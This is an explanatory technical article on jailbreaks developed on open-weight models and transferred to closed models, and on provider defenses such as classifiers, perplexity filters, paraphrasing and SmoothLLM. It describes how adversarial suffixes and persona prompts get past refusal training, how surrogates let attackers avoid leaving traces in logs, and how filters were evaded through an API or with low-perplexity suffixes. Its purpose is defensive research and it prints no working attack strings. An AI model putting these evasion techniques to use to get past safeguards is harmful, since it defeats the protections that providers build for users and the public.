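# Closed-model defenses against attacks transferred from open-weight models

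## What a transferred attack is and where a closed provider can stop it

In a transferred attack, the attacker finds a prompt that makes an open-weight large language model misbehave, then sends the same prompt to a closed model. Anyone can download, inspect, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are examples. A closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on its provider's servers. Users reach it only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), so the attacker has never seen its parameters.

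Misbehaving here means answering a request that the developer trained the model to refuse. After a model has learned to predict text, developers fine-tune it on sample conversations and adjust it toward the answers that raters prefer. This includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests for help with things such as weapons and fraud. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) lists several common kinds, including role-play, translation into a language with little training data, and the adversarial suffix, a string appended to a request to make the model comply. The suffix often looks like gibberish to people.

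According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), leading closed providers combine refusal training with classifiers that screen content and with enforcement of their usage policies. They can do this because every request passes through their servers. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machine can leave these checks off, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a basic difficulty in managing the risks of open models. The same document puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier, so an attacker has capable models to practice on.

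The surrogate is the open model the attacker works on, and the target is the closed system, including its filters and monitoring. The attacker has full access to the surrogate but only query access to the target. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it beyond, perhaps, the answers to their own queries. Developing a jailbreak on a surrogate also avoids the trail of failed attempts that querying the closed model would leave in the provider's logs, so nothing appears there until the finished prompt arrives.

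Researchers score attacks by their success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) divide the number of prompts that a suffix jailbreaks by the number they tried it on. Published rates need care to compare because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, they differ in which requests they cover, who or what judges an answer harmful, and how many tries the attacker gets. If each try works independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an attack that works one time in ten reaches a 65 percent success rate when the researcher counts the best of ten tries.

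### The 2023 demonstration

Researchers had already studied transferred attacks in image classifiers for years when the attacks became a concern for closed language models in July 2023. That month, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that suffixes developed automatically on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots. The surrogates were Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models, each in 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The targets were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 1 (in its smaller "Instant" version) and Claude 2 from Anthropic, and PaLM 2 from Google. The researchers tried 388 harmful requests on each target.

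| Target | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

People usually quote the last column, which counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked. That rule alone raises GPT-4's rate from 29 to 47 percent. The PaLM 2 row uses an even looser rule, because the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. They judged an answer harmful if it made a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, so a success is only weak evidence that the answer would have been useful to anyone.

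Even so, the single-suffix column is striking for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2, since the attackers had no access to the models' internals. When Zou and colleagues developed a suffix on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and tested it on that same model, it worked on 98 of 100 new requests. The equivalent figure for Llama 2 was 84. None of the closed targets came near those rates with one suffix. The rates also vary widely between targets. Claude 2 complied with about eight requests out of 388. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and the researchers suspected that this resemblance helped the attack on GPT-3.5.

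These results are for models from early and mid 2023, and later researchers had trouble reproducing them. But the results still show that attacks can transfer from open-weight models to closed ones.

### Four conditions for success

For a transferred attack to get a harmful answer out of a closed system, four things have to go right for the attacker.

1. The target model responds to the prompt as the surrogate did.
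2. The prompt passes whatever checks the provider runs on inputs.
3. The answer passes whatever checks the provider runs on outputs.
4. The attack still works on the day somebody uses it.

The attack succeeds only if all four conditions hold, so its success rate can't exceed the rate at which the least likely condition holds. If an input filter lets through 5 percent of the attack prompts, the attack succeeds at most 5 percent of the time, however closely the target resembles the surrogate.

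Of the four conditions, similarity between the two models is the only one for which the attacker can rely on the surrogate as a stand-in. Angell and colleagues link this similarity to how alike the models' internal representations of prompts are. A provider can try to reduce it by changing its own model, either through further refusal training or through circuit-breaker training, which disrupts the model's internal representations when it begins to produce harmful content. For each method, it is an open question whether the training makes the target less like the surrogate or only makes it harder to jailbreak by any means, and the answer affects what an attacker can do next.

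Input checks run before the model generates any text. A perplexity filter measures how improbable the incoming text is according to a language model and blocks prompts that look like gibberish. An input classifier is a separate model that flags harmful prompts. Zou and colleagues probably encountered an input check in their 2023 experiments. Claude's chat page often returned no model answer, apparently because a filter had already rejected the request. The API had no such filter, so a prompt blocked on the chat page could still reach the model that way. The researchers were skeptical of the filter because, they wrote, similar detectors in image recognition had always failed eventually, as attackers learned to fool the detector and the model together.

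That argument assumes an attacker who can practice against the detector. A surrogate downloaded from the internet comes without the provider's filter, so the attacker can't learn from success on the surrogate whether the prompt will pass the filter. The same is largely true of output checks. An output classifier judges the answer, and an exchange classifier judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. Neither needs to recognize the trick in the prompt if the answer is plainly harmful. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, can check both prompts and answers. Some providers also use linear probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations as it works and so can catch an exchange based on either the prompt or the answer.

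The last condition concerns time, because a suffix that works in the laboratory may be useless within days if the provider has seen it. Providers try to shorten the time a suffix works through monitoring, closing abusive accounts, and rapid patching, which means updating safeguards soon after a new jailbreak appears, usually by retraining a classifier. In the early 2023 case, Zou and colleagues told the companies about their results before publishing, and warned on the project's website that some of the exact strings would probably stop working. They doubted that anyone could patch the underlying weakness so easily. After a patch blocks one string, another from the same surrogate may still transfer.

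A published success rate on a closed target usually combines the first three conditions into one number. Claude 2's 2.1 percent is hard to interpret because a refusal by the model and a block by a filter can look alike from outside. The figure may reflect a model that responded differently from Vicuna, a filter in front of the model, or both.

### Telling a broken transfer from a harder target

A defense can reduce transferred attacks by breaking the transfer, so that success on the surrogate no longer predicts success on the target, or by making every attack harder, whether or not it was developed on a surrogate. Both are worth having, but if a defense only breaks the transfer, an attacker who can work on the target directly has lost little. The provider's safety then depends on how well it limits and monitors queries.

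A defense is specific to transfer to the extent that it reduces the success rate of a transferred attack proportionally more than that of an attack developed directly against the target. If the defense changes the transferred attack's success rate from T₀ to T₁ and the direct attack's from D₀ to D₁, then T₁/T₀ should be smaller than D₁/D₀. When the two ratios are about equal, the defense has made attacks harder in general. A defense that reduces both success rates to zero is excellent security, but the result provides no evidence about transfer.

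The clearest worked example comes from image recognition, where an attack is a tiny change to a picture that makes a classifier mislabel it. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed a defense only against attacks built on publicly available models. They prepared altered images on three or four public models and trained their own classifier to label those images correctly. They tested it against 264 transferred attacks, pairing 24 public models with 11 attack methods. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier kept about 62 percent accuracy under the strongest of these attacks, compared with 36 percent for the best comparison model and zero for an undefended model. The comparison model had undergone ordinary adversarial training, in which developers attack the model being trained and teach it the right answers.

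The defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0 percent against an attacker with full access to it. By the test above, the defense is almost purely transfer-specific.

Full access is more than an attacker on a closed system would have, so the results for query access are the more telling ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, Sitawarin and colleagues compared the two kinds of training under two kinds of attack:

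| Training | Accuracy under the strongest transferred attack | Accuracy under a direct attack with 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 68.8% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 88.6% | 8.8% |

Adversarial training gives nearly the same protection in both columns, while PubDef does far better against transferred attacks but collapses under repeated queries. The researchers expected this and meant PubDef to be used with defenses against repeated queries. When they added one such defense, random noise, PubDef's accuracy under the 1,000-query attack rose to between 76 and 80 percent, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell by a few points. They also acknowledged that a well-funded attacker might get past PubDef by training a private surrogate, because the defense is fitted to public models.

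The test is harder to apply to language models. Outsiders can only query a closed model, so only the provider can run a direct attack with full access. The transferred and direct rates must also be measured on the same requests, with the same judge and number of tries, or the objections that Chouldechova and colleagues raise will apply. Ratios between low rates are unreliable because they depend on so few answers. In a test of 388 requests, a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent is a difference of about four answers. When researchers publish only one of the two rates, readers can't tell from the numbers whether a defense breaks transfer and have to judge by how the defense works.

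## Why attacks carry over between models, and when they fail to

Understanding why attacks transfer helps in judging whether a defense prevents transfer. Models from different companies have different parameters and often different architectures and training data, so it isn't obvious why a prompt that defeats one should defeat another. Most explanations start from the models' internal representations, the long lists of numbers (activations) that a model computes from a prompt while producing its answer.

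### Models that represent prompts alike

Angell and colleagues compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. The researchers call the average of the ten grades the jailbreak's strength on that model, and they count the jailbreak as successful if the highest grade is at least 0.5.

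They measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each model, they recorded the representation of every prompt about four-fifths of the way through the network, then listed the 100 other prompts whose representations lay closest to it. The similarity score is the overlap between the two models' lists:

similarity = (neighbor pairs found in both models) / (neighbor pairs found in at least one)

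If two models have half of their 100 nearest neighbors in common for every prompt, they share 50 of 150 distinct neighbors, and the score is one third. The score depends only on which prompts lie near each other, so it works for models of different sizes and doesn't change if all of a model's representations are rotated together.

Two factors predicted transfer: the jailbreak's strength on the surrogate and the similarity of the two models. To test how well strength predicted success, the researchers in effect paired a jailbreak that worked on the target with one that failed there, and measured how often the working one had been stronger on the surrogate. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions improved as similarity rose and were never poor for highly similar models, though they were also good for some dissimilar pairs. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said similarity "loosely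 correlates" with transfer, and that the relationship is tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Only six of the 20 models are that large, so the tighter relationship is based on 15 pairs of models. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llamas.

This kind of prediction ranks jailbreaks but gives little information about how many succeed. The strongest jailbreaks on a surrogate can be the most likely to work on the target even if nearly all of them fail there, so the result is compatible with low success rates on closed models. When the researchers trained one open model to imitate another's harmless answers, both similarity and transfer increased, which suggests that the link between them is causal.

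A listener at the talk objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse very differently. Angell conceded that such counterexamples exist, but replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so a correlation is more impressive. The reply is a fair defense of the experiment, but the objection matters for anyone designing safeguards because it means a company could change how its model refuses while barely changing the similarity score.

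Transfer also depends on the kind of jailbreak. The final version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), reports that persona-style prompts, which wrap a request in a role or a respectable purpose, transfer far more often than cipher-based prompts, which disguise the request's letters. The researchers think that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. In the talk, Angell also said that ciphers can fail for a simpler reason, which is that the model may not understand the request and so gives a useless answer without refusing. If that is the main reason, ciphers may transfer better to more capable models.

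### The refusal direction

Ball and colleagues studied adversarial suffixes, which let them separate the effect of the request from the effect of the added string. Their analysis uses the refusal direction, which other researchers had found earlier. To compute it, they take a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at the end of each prompt in one layer of the model, and subtract one average from the other:

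refusal direction = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The direction marks harmful text and also affects whether a model refuses. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

The team used four open models: Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Vicuna (13 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion). For each model, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

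They tested three predictors of success. Refusal connectivity is how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction. Suffix push is how far the suffix moves the activations back along that direction, away from refusal. Orthogonal shift is how far it moves them in all other directions. The table shows results from a statistical model that includes all three predictors. Each number is the change in the log-odds of success when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

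| Predictor | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push helps the attack in all four models and has the largest effect of the three predictors in all but Vicuna. Increasing it by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and about 37 in Llama 2. The orthogonal shift has a small effect, which helps the attack in some models and hinders it in others. Similarity of meaning between requests explains less than 5 percent of the variation in any model, so a suffix made for one request is little more likely to work on others about the same subject. Together, the three predictors explain between 19 and 69 percent of the variation, depending on the model.

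These figures describe transfer from one request to another within a single model. Between models, Ball and colleagues tested only Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked fairly often on Qwen, which is the easier model to jailbreak, and the same predictors explained which ones worked. Suffixes from Qwen almost never worked on Llama 3.2, and with so few successes none of the predictors was significant. Similarity can't explain this difference because it is the same in both directions, so the target's resistance evidently matters as well as its similarity to the surrogate. Angell's team averaged the two directions for each pair of models, so their main comparison would not show such an asymmetry.

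Some evidence suggests that other kinds of jailbreak act on the same mechanism. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026), Ball and two coauthors extracted a direction in activation space from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken jailbreaks of quite different classes. They also found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced how harmful the model represented the prompt as being. If many jailbreaks exploit one mechanism and separately trained models develop similar versions of it, transfer is much less surprising.

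### Changing the text and changing the representation

Text jailbreaks transfer between language models, and altered pictures transfer between image classifiers. But two research teams found in 2024 that altered pictures hardly transfer between vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes this difference to where the attacker makes the change. A data-space attack changes the input, such as the words of a prompt, while a representation-space attack changes the numbers inside the model.

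They prove the difference in a simple case. Suppose a network turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes its output as f(x) = w·φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, for example a rotation. Its output is

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x),

which equals the first network's output for every possible input. Any change to the input therefore does exactly the same damage to both. Now suppose the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), and in general these differ. If Q is a random rotation, an attack built for the first network pushes the second the wrong way half the time. The average size of its effect, as a fraction of the effect on the first network, is about √(2/πH), where H is the number of dimensions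 in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions that is a little over 1 percent.

The experiments mostly agree with the proof. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Images altered to fool one classifier fooled the others almost as often, while perturbations inside the network rarely transferred, except to a limited extent in the first layer. For language models, they used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model had almost no effect on others with representations of the same size, although the method was unstable and its results varied between runs. Text suffixes did transfer between vision-language models. Suffixes developed on two of 16 models had success rates from 0 to 100 percent on the rest. There was some sign that rates were higher between models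 that shared an underlying language model.

On this account, altered pictures fail to transfer because each vision-language model has its own projector, a component that converts an image into representations the language model can use. Separately trained projectors produce representations that don't line up, so an altered picture acts like a representation-space attack.

Gupta and colleagues also found exceptions. Soft prompts transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that they had fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. The average cosine similarity between these versions' representations was above 0.9 (1 means that two representations point the same way), compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Image attacks also transferred when the researchers applied them to the projector's output. A later version of the paper, *Understanding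 Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, describes the misalignment of internal interfaces as "a natural defense against transfer attacks."

Angell's team attributes the transfer of text jailbreaks to shared representations, while Gupta's team shows that text attacks can transfer perfectly between models whose representations don't match. The two teams define a match differently. Cosine similarity compares the coordinates themselves, so a rotation destroys it. A rotation doesn't change Angell's neighbor lists, so if Q is a rotation, the two networks in the proof would get the highest possible score on that measure. A text attack therefore needs two models that treat prompts alike, but they don't have to use the same internal coordinates. Users of a closed language model can send it text and often pictures, but they can't reach its representations directly, so text is the main concern for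 its provider.

### Suffixes that did not transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) made the most direct challenge to the idea that suffixes transfer freely. They developed suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, as in the 2023 demonstration, and tried them on 13 open models. They reported only the increase in success rate over the plain request, averaged over three suffixes for each set of surrogates, so the attack was not credited for harmful requests that a model already answered.

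The suffixes had some effect on two models, Guanaco and MPT-7B-Chat. On average, they had no effect on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma or on one of the Starling models. Developers had trained these three models for safety with preference optimization, which adjusts a model toward the answers raters prefer. Even within the Llama 2 family, suffixes developed on the smaller model failed on the larger one, and vice versa.

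Preference optimization seems to have made these models harder to attack by suffix in general, not just by transferred suffixes, because direct attacks also do poorly. When Meade and colleagues developed suffixes on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on that same model, the success rate rose by only 4 percentage points on average. Suffixes that barely work on the model they were developed on have little success to transfer to others.

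Models that had learned to refuse from example answers alone were much less robust to attack. The researchers fine-tuned a base Llama 2 model on answers from its chat version, and the copy gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2 percent of plain requests across five benchmarks. But suffixes developed directly on the copy worked after only a few search steps. A test with plain requests alone would have missed this weakness.

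The difficulty of attacking the preference-optimized models is less certain. Zou and colleagues had an 84 percent success rate when they attacked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 directly, though they used a different judge. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and two of their three suffixes for the 13-billion-parameter version never produced a harmful answer, so more computing time might have raised the success rate. Ball and colleagues, who used 100 suffixes per request, found that suffixes transferred more easily between requests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 than on Llama 3.2.

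The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues found that a typical suffix doesn't work on most other models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, saw little transfer to GPT-4, and never claimed that transferable suffixes don't exist. An attacker who can try many suffixes needs only one that works, and Ball and colleagues found that some suffixes are far more potent than others, so an average over three can miss the potent ones. Angell's team used a much wider range of jailbreaks, including the persona-style prompts that transfer best. One possible conflict is that Angell's team found no highly similar models with weak transfer, while the two Llama 2 models may be such a pair. But Angell's team didn't measure Llama 2's similarity to other models, and Meade's team didn't measure similarity at all.

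### Small open models as stand-ins

Outsiders can't measure similarity or the refusal direction in a closed model, because both measurements require the model's activations. The claim that similarity drives transfer to closed models is therefore an extrapolation from open models, mostly small ones. None of the open models that Ball and colleagues or Meade and colleagues used had more than 13 billion parameters.

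The extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. One theory that Angell and colleagues draw on is that models converge on similar representations as they grow. If so, large closed models may resemble the best open ones more closely than small models resemble each other. But closed models may have had more thorough safety training. Angell said in the talk that suffix attacks no longer work well on most models, so suffix results from 2023 and 2024 may be a poor guide to current closed systems.

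Results from closed systems can't settle why attacks transfer. Meade and colleagues drew no conclusions from their GPT results because patches and filters might have affected them. *JailBound* (2026) reported that attacks from an open Qwen model transferred least to systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, but said its data did not establish whether model similarity or shared weaknesses in refusal were responsible.

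### What a defender could change

Training a model from scratch might already make it different enough from any surrogate to resist transferred attacks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference a new training run makes. They took 1-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different datasets, three times on each. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, producing 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and correlated these rates between pairs of models.

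| What the two models share | Correlation | How often one model's most effective prompts break the other, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% |

A new pretraining run has a much larger effect on which jailbreaks work than repeating the safety training does, and changing the data as well adds little. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in only 27 percent of pairs after a new pretraining run, compared with 67 percent after repeated safety training. This looks encouraging for defenders, because an attacker who ranks jailbreaks on a surrogate will often get the order wrong.

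The last column shows much less protection against the tenth of prompts that most often broke the first model. These prompts broke a model from a different run on the same data only about 7 percent less often. Training on different data lowered the figure by about one more point. A company that trains its own model already has a separate run, so it has that small protection and gains little by training again. But Chang and colleagues gave all their models the same architecture and safety training recipe, so models from different companies probably differ more than these did.

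The first row matters for companies that release open-weight models and also sell access to closed ones, because an open model may be an unusually good surrogate for a closed model from the same pretraining run. Using different safety training for each model might reduce the risk, but Chang and colleagues didn't test that.

Gupta proved that text attacks transfer perfectly between networks that differ only in their internal coordinates, so scrambling a model's coordinates would not stop them. A private projector gives some protection against altered images, as long as no open model has an aligned one. Better refusal training can lower attack success rates without making the model less similar to a surrogate, as the preference-optimized models seem to show.

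Transfer may even help the defender. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether small models can check a prompt before the main model receives it. In the paper's example, a jailbreak made for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 also drew an unsafe answer from a 125-million-parameter model. If jailbreaks for large models regularly worked on small ones, an unsafe answer from the small model could reveal that the prompt is a jailbreak. Because this check depends on transfer, it would become less useful if the provider made its main model respond very differently from the small ones.

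Angell and colleagues conclude that providers should put more effort into safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers. They argue that stronger refusal training does not remove the similarity between models that attackers exploit. Providers can also add and update outside safeguards without retraining the model.

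## Perplexity filters and other treatments of the incoming prompt

The simplest safeguards outside the model act on the incoming prompt. Perplexity filters block gibberish, and other methods rewrite the prompt or change it at random to try to disrupt an attack. Researchers began publishing tests of these defenses within weeks of the 2023 demonstration.

### How a perplexity filter works

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of each token given those before it. For a text of t tokens,

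perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the tokens of two invented texts:

| Text | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary sentence | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 |
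| Four random word fragments | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The sentence's four probabilities multiply to 0.0001. The fourth root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is its inverse, 10. The same steps give the random fragments a perplexity of 10,000, so a filter with a threshold of, say, 1,000 would pass the sentence and block the fragments.

Real attack prompts combine a request in ordinary language with an adversarial suffix, so the request lowers the perplexity of the whole prompt. If a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000 follows a 20-token request with a perplexity of 10, the whole prompt scores about 316. If the same suffix follows 180 tokens of ordinary text, the score is only about 20, which is below any usable threshold. A windowed filter avoids this dilution by splitting the prompt into short windows and scoring it by the highest-perplexity window. With ten-token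 windows, the suffix fills two windows that each score about 10,000, however much ordinary text comes before them. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* extends this idea by checking for suspicious text one token at a time.

### The 2023 tests

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on five open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They developed 20-token suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, using the method from the 2023 demonstration. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so those requests all passed the filter and the model had to refuse them itself. The windowed filter, with ten-token windows, caught every prompt with a suffix. The plain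 filter missed 1 percent of these prompts on one model and none on the others, since the requests were too short to dilute the suffixes' high perplexity much.

The filters also blocked harmless prompts. On a set of ordinary instructions, the average false positive rate was 6.3 percent for the plain filter and 8.9 percent for the windowed filter. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5 to 16 percent, depending on which model calculated the perplexity. Jain and colleagues called losing one harmless query in ten "untenable", and the rarity of attacks makes the problem worse. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that blocks 9 percent of harmless prompts stops about 900 of them for every attack it catches.

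Jain and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks that aimed for both low perplexity and a harmful answer. With the tools of 2023, the two aims conflicted. Suffixes that nearly always passed the plain filter passed the windowed one only about 20 percent of the time, and lowering perplexity further made the attack no more effective than a plain request. In the most successful variant, 52 percent of attacks worked without a filter and 32 percent passed the windowed filter. The filters' resistance was a surprise because such detectors had failed in image recognition. Jain and colleagues warned that better search methods for text might change this result.

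In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, to calculate the perplexity of about 175,000 harmless prompts, 1,407 suffix prompts developed on Vicuna, and 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4. Nearly 90 percent of the suffix prompts scored above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, so the researchers concluded that a threshold alone would cause too many false positives.

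To fix this, they trained a small classifier on the prompt's perplexity and length. Length helps because a suffix makes a prompt longer, whereas many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity were very short. They rated each method by its F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and gives more weight to the first. A perplexity threshold of 400 scored 83 percent, a threshold of 1,000 scored 87 percent, and the classifier scored 94 percent.

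In the test data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 suffix prompts and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. Judging by its scores, it wrongly flagged about one of roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. The false-positive rate would probably be higher in a public service, because only about 7,000 of the original 175,000 prompts came from people's conversations with GPT-4. Most of the others came from instruction sets and reading-comprehension collections, which are tidier than what users type.

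### Harmless text that looks improbable

Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity in harmless prompts that contained code, mathematics, languages other than English, misspellings or irregular symbols. Single words and short phrases also scored high. Perplexity measures how poorly the scoring model predicts a text, so an ordinary sentence in a language that was rare in the model's training data can score high, as random text does.

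A single typo can also raise perplexity sharply. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), adding one letter to the end of a four-word sentence raised its GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045, which would put it over Alon and Kamfonas's higher threshold. Replacing the last word with its opposite raised the perplexity only to 237, even though it reversed the sentence's meaning.

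An average false positive rate therefore doesn't show which users are blocked most often. A filter that blocks 1 percent of all harmless prompts could block a much higher percentage of those from programmers or from speakers of less common languages. A provider could set separate thresholds for different kinds of text, but would then have to identify the kind reliably. It also can't reuse a threshold from a published study, because perplexities from different language models are not comparable (*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, 2024).

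### Paraphrasing and retokenization

Instead of blocking a suspicious prompt, a provider can rewrite it. Paraphrasing passes the prompt through a second language model that restates it in other words. The request should survive, while a meaningless suffix should disappear because it has nothing to restate. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser and measured attack success rates on three open models:

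| Target | Suffix attack | Suffix attack after paraphrasing | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing the prompt removes almost all of the adversarial suffix's effect, but the target model still has to refuse the request that remains. Alpaca answers nearly all harmful requests even without the suffix, so paraphrasing helps it little. The small improvement came from cases where the paraphraser refused to restate the request.

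Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Sometimes the paraphraser answered an instruction instead of restating it, and the main model then thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphraser could defeat it. They expected this to be much harder when the paraphraser is private, as it is at a closed provider.

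Retokenization is a milder treatment that keeps the text but changes how it is divided into tokens. For example, the model might receive "studying" as "study" and "ing". The idea is that a suffix depends on an exact sequence of tokens, while ordinary language still makes sense in smaller pieces. When Jain and colleagues split tokens at random, the attack's success rate fell from 79 to 52 percent on Vicuna and from 95 to 52 percent on Guanaco, but did not fall on Falcon. Vicuna also answered 11 percent of harmful requests without an attack suffix, up from 6 percent. The researchers suspected that it had learned to refuse requests only in their usual tokenization. Retokenization reduced the attack's success much less than paraphrasing did, and it still lowered the quality of ordinary answers.

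### Random changes and a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fragility of suffixes. Changing a tenth of a suffix's characters at random often brought its success rate below 1 percent. The defense makes several copies of the incoming prompt, changes a small percentage of the characters in each, and has the model answer them all. An automatic judge classifies each answer as harmful or not, and the user receives one of the answers from the majority group.

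The vote makes an unreliable treatment more reliable. If a random change defuses an attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of N copies are harmless is

Σ C(N, k) × αᵏ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from N/2 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. With α = 0.8, one altered copy stops 80 percent of attempts, while a vote among ten stops 99.4 percent. Robey and colleagues derived α for suffixes that always fail once a certain number of their characters have changed. This assumption is a simplification, and the resulting guarantee applies only to suffix attacks.

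They tested the defense on closed models with suffixes developed on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Without it, the success rates were:

| Target | Suffixes from Llama 2 | Suffixes from Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude 1 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude 2 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 27.9% | 24.9% |

With SmoothLLM, every attack success rate fell below 1 percent. For suffixes from Llama 2, the evidence comes mainly from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, because both Claude models were already below 1 percent without it and GPT-4 was not far above. Robey and colleagues attributed GPT-4's low rate to patches OpenAI had made since the 2023 demonstration. For each model, they reported the best result from 30 combinations of settings, which makes the defense look more effective than it would be in practice, because a provider has to choose its settings before seeing the attack.

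SmoothLLM worked about as well on the models where the suffixes originated. The attack success rate fell from 98 percent to below 1 percent on Vicuna, and from about 51 percent to below 1 percent on Llama 2. Since direct and transferred attacks both nearly vanish, the defense evidently makes suffix attacks harder in general, and there is no sign that it specifically disrupts transfer. An attack the researchers adapted to SmoothLLM did no better than the original.

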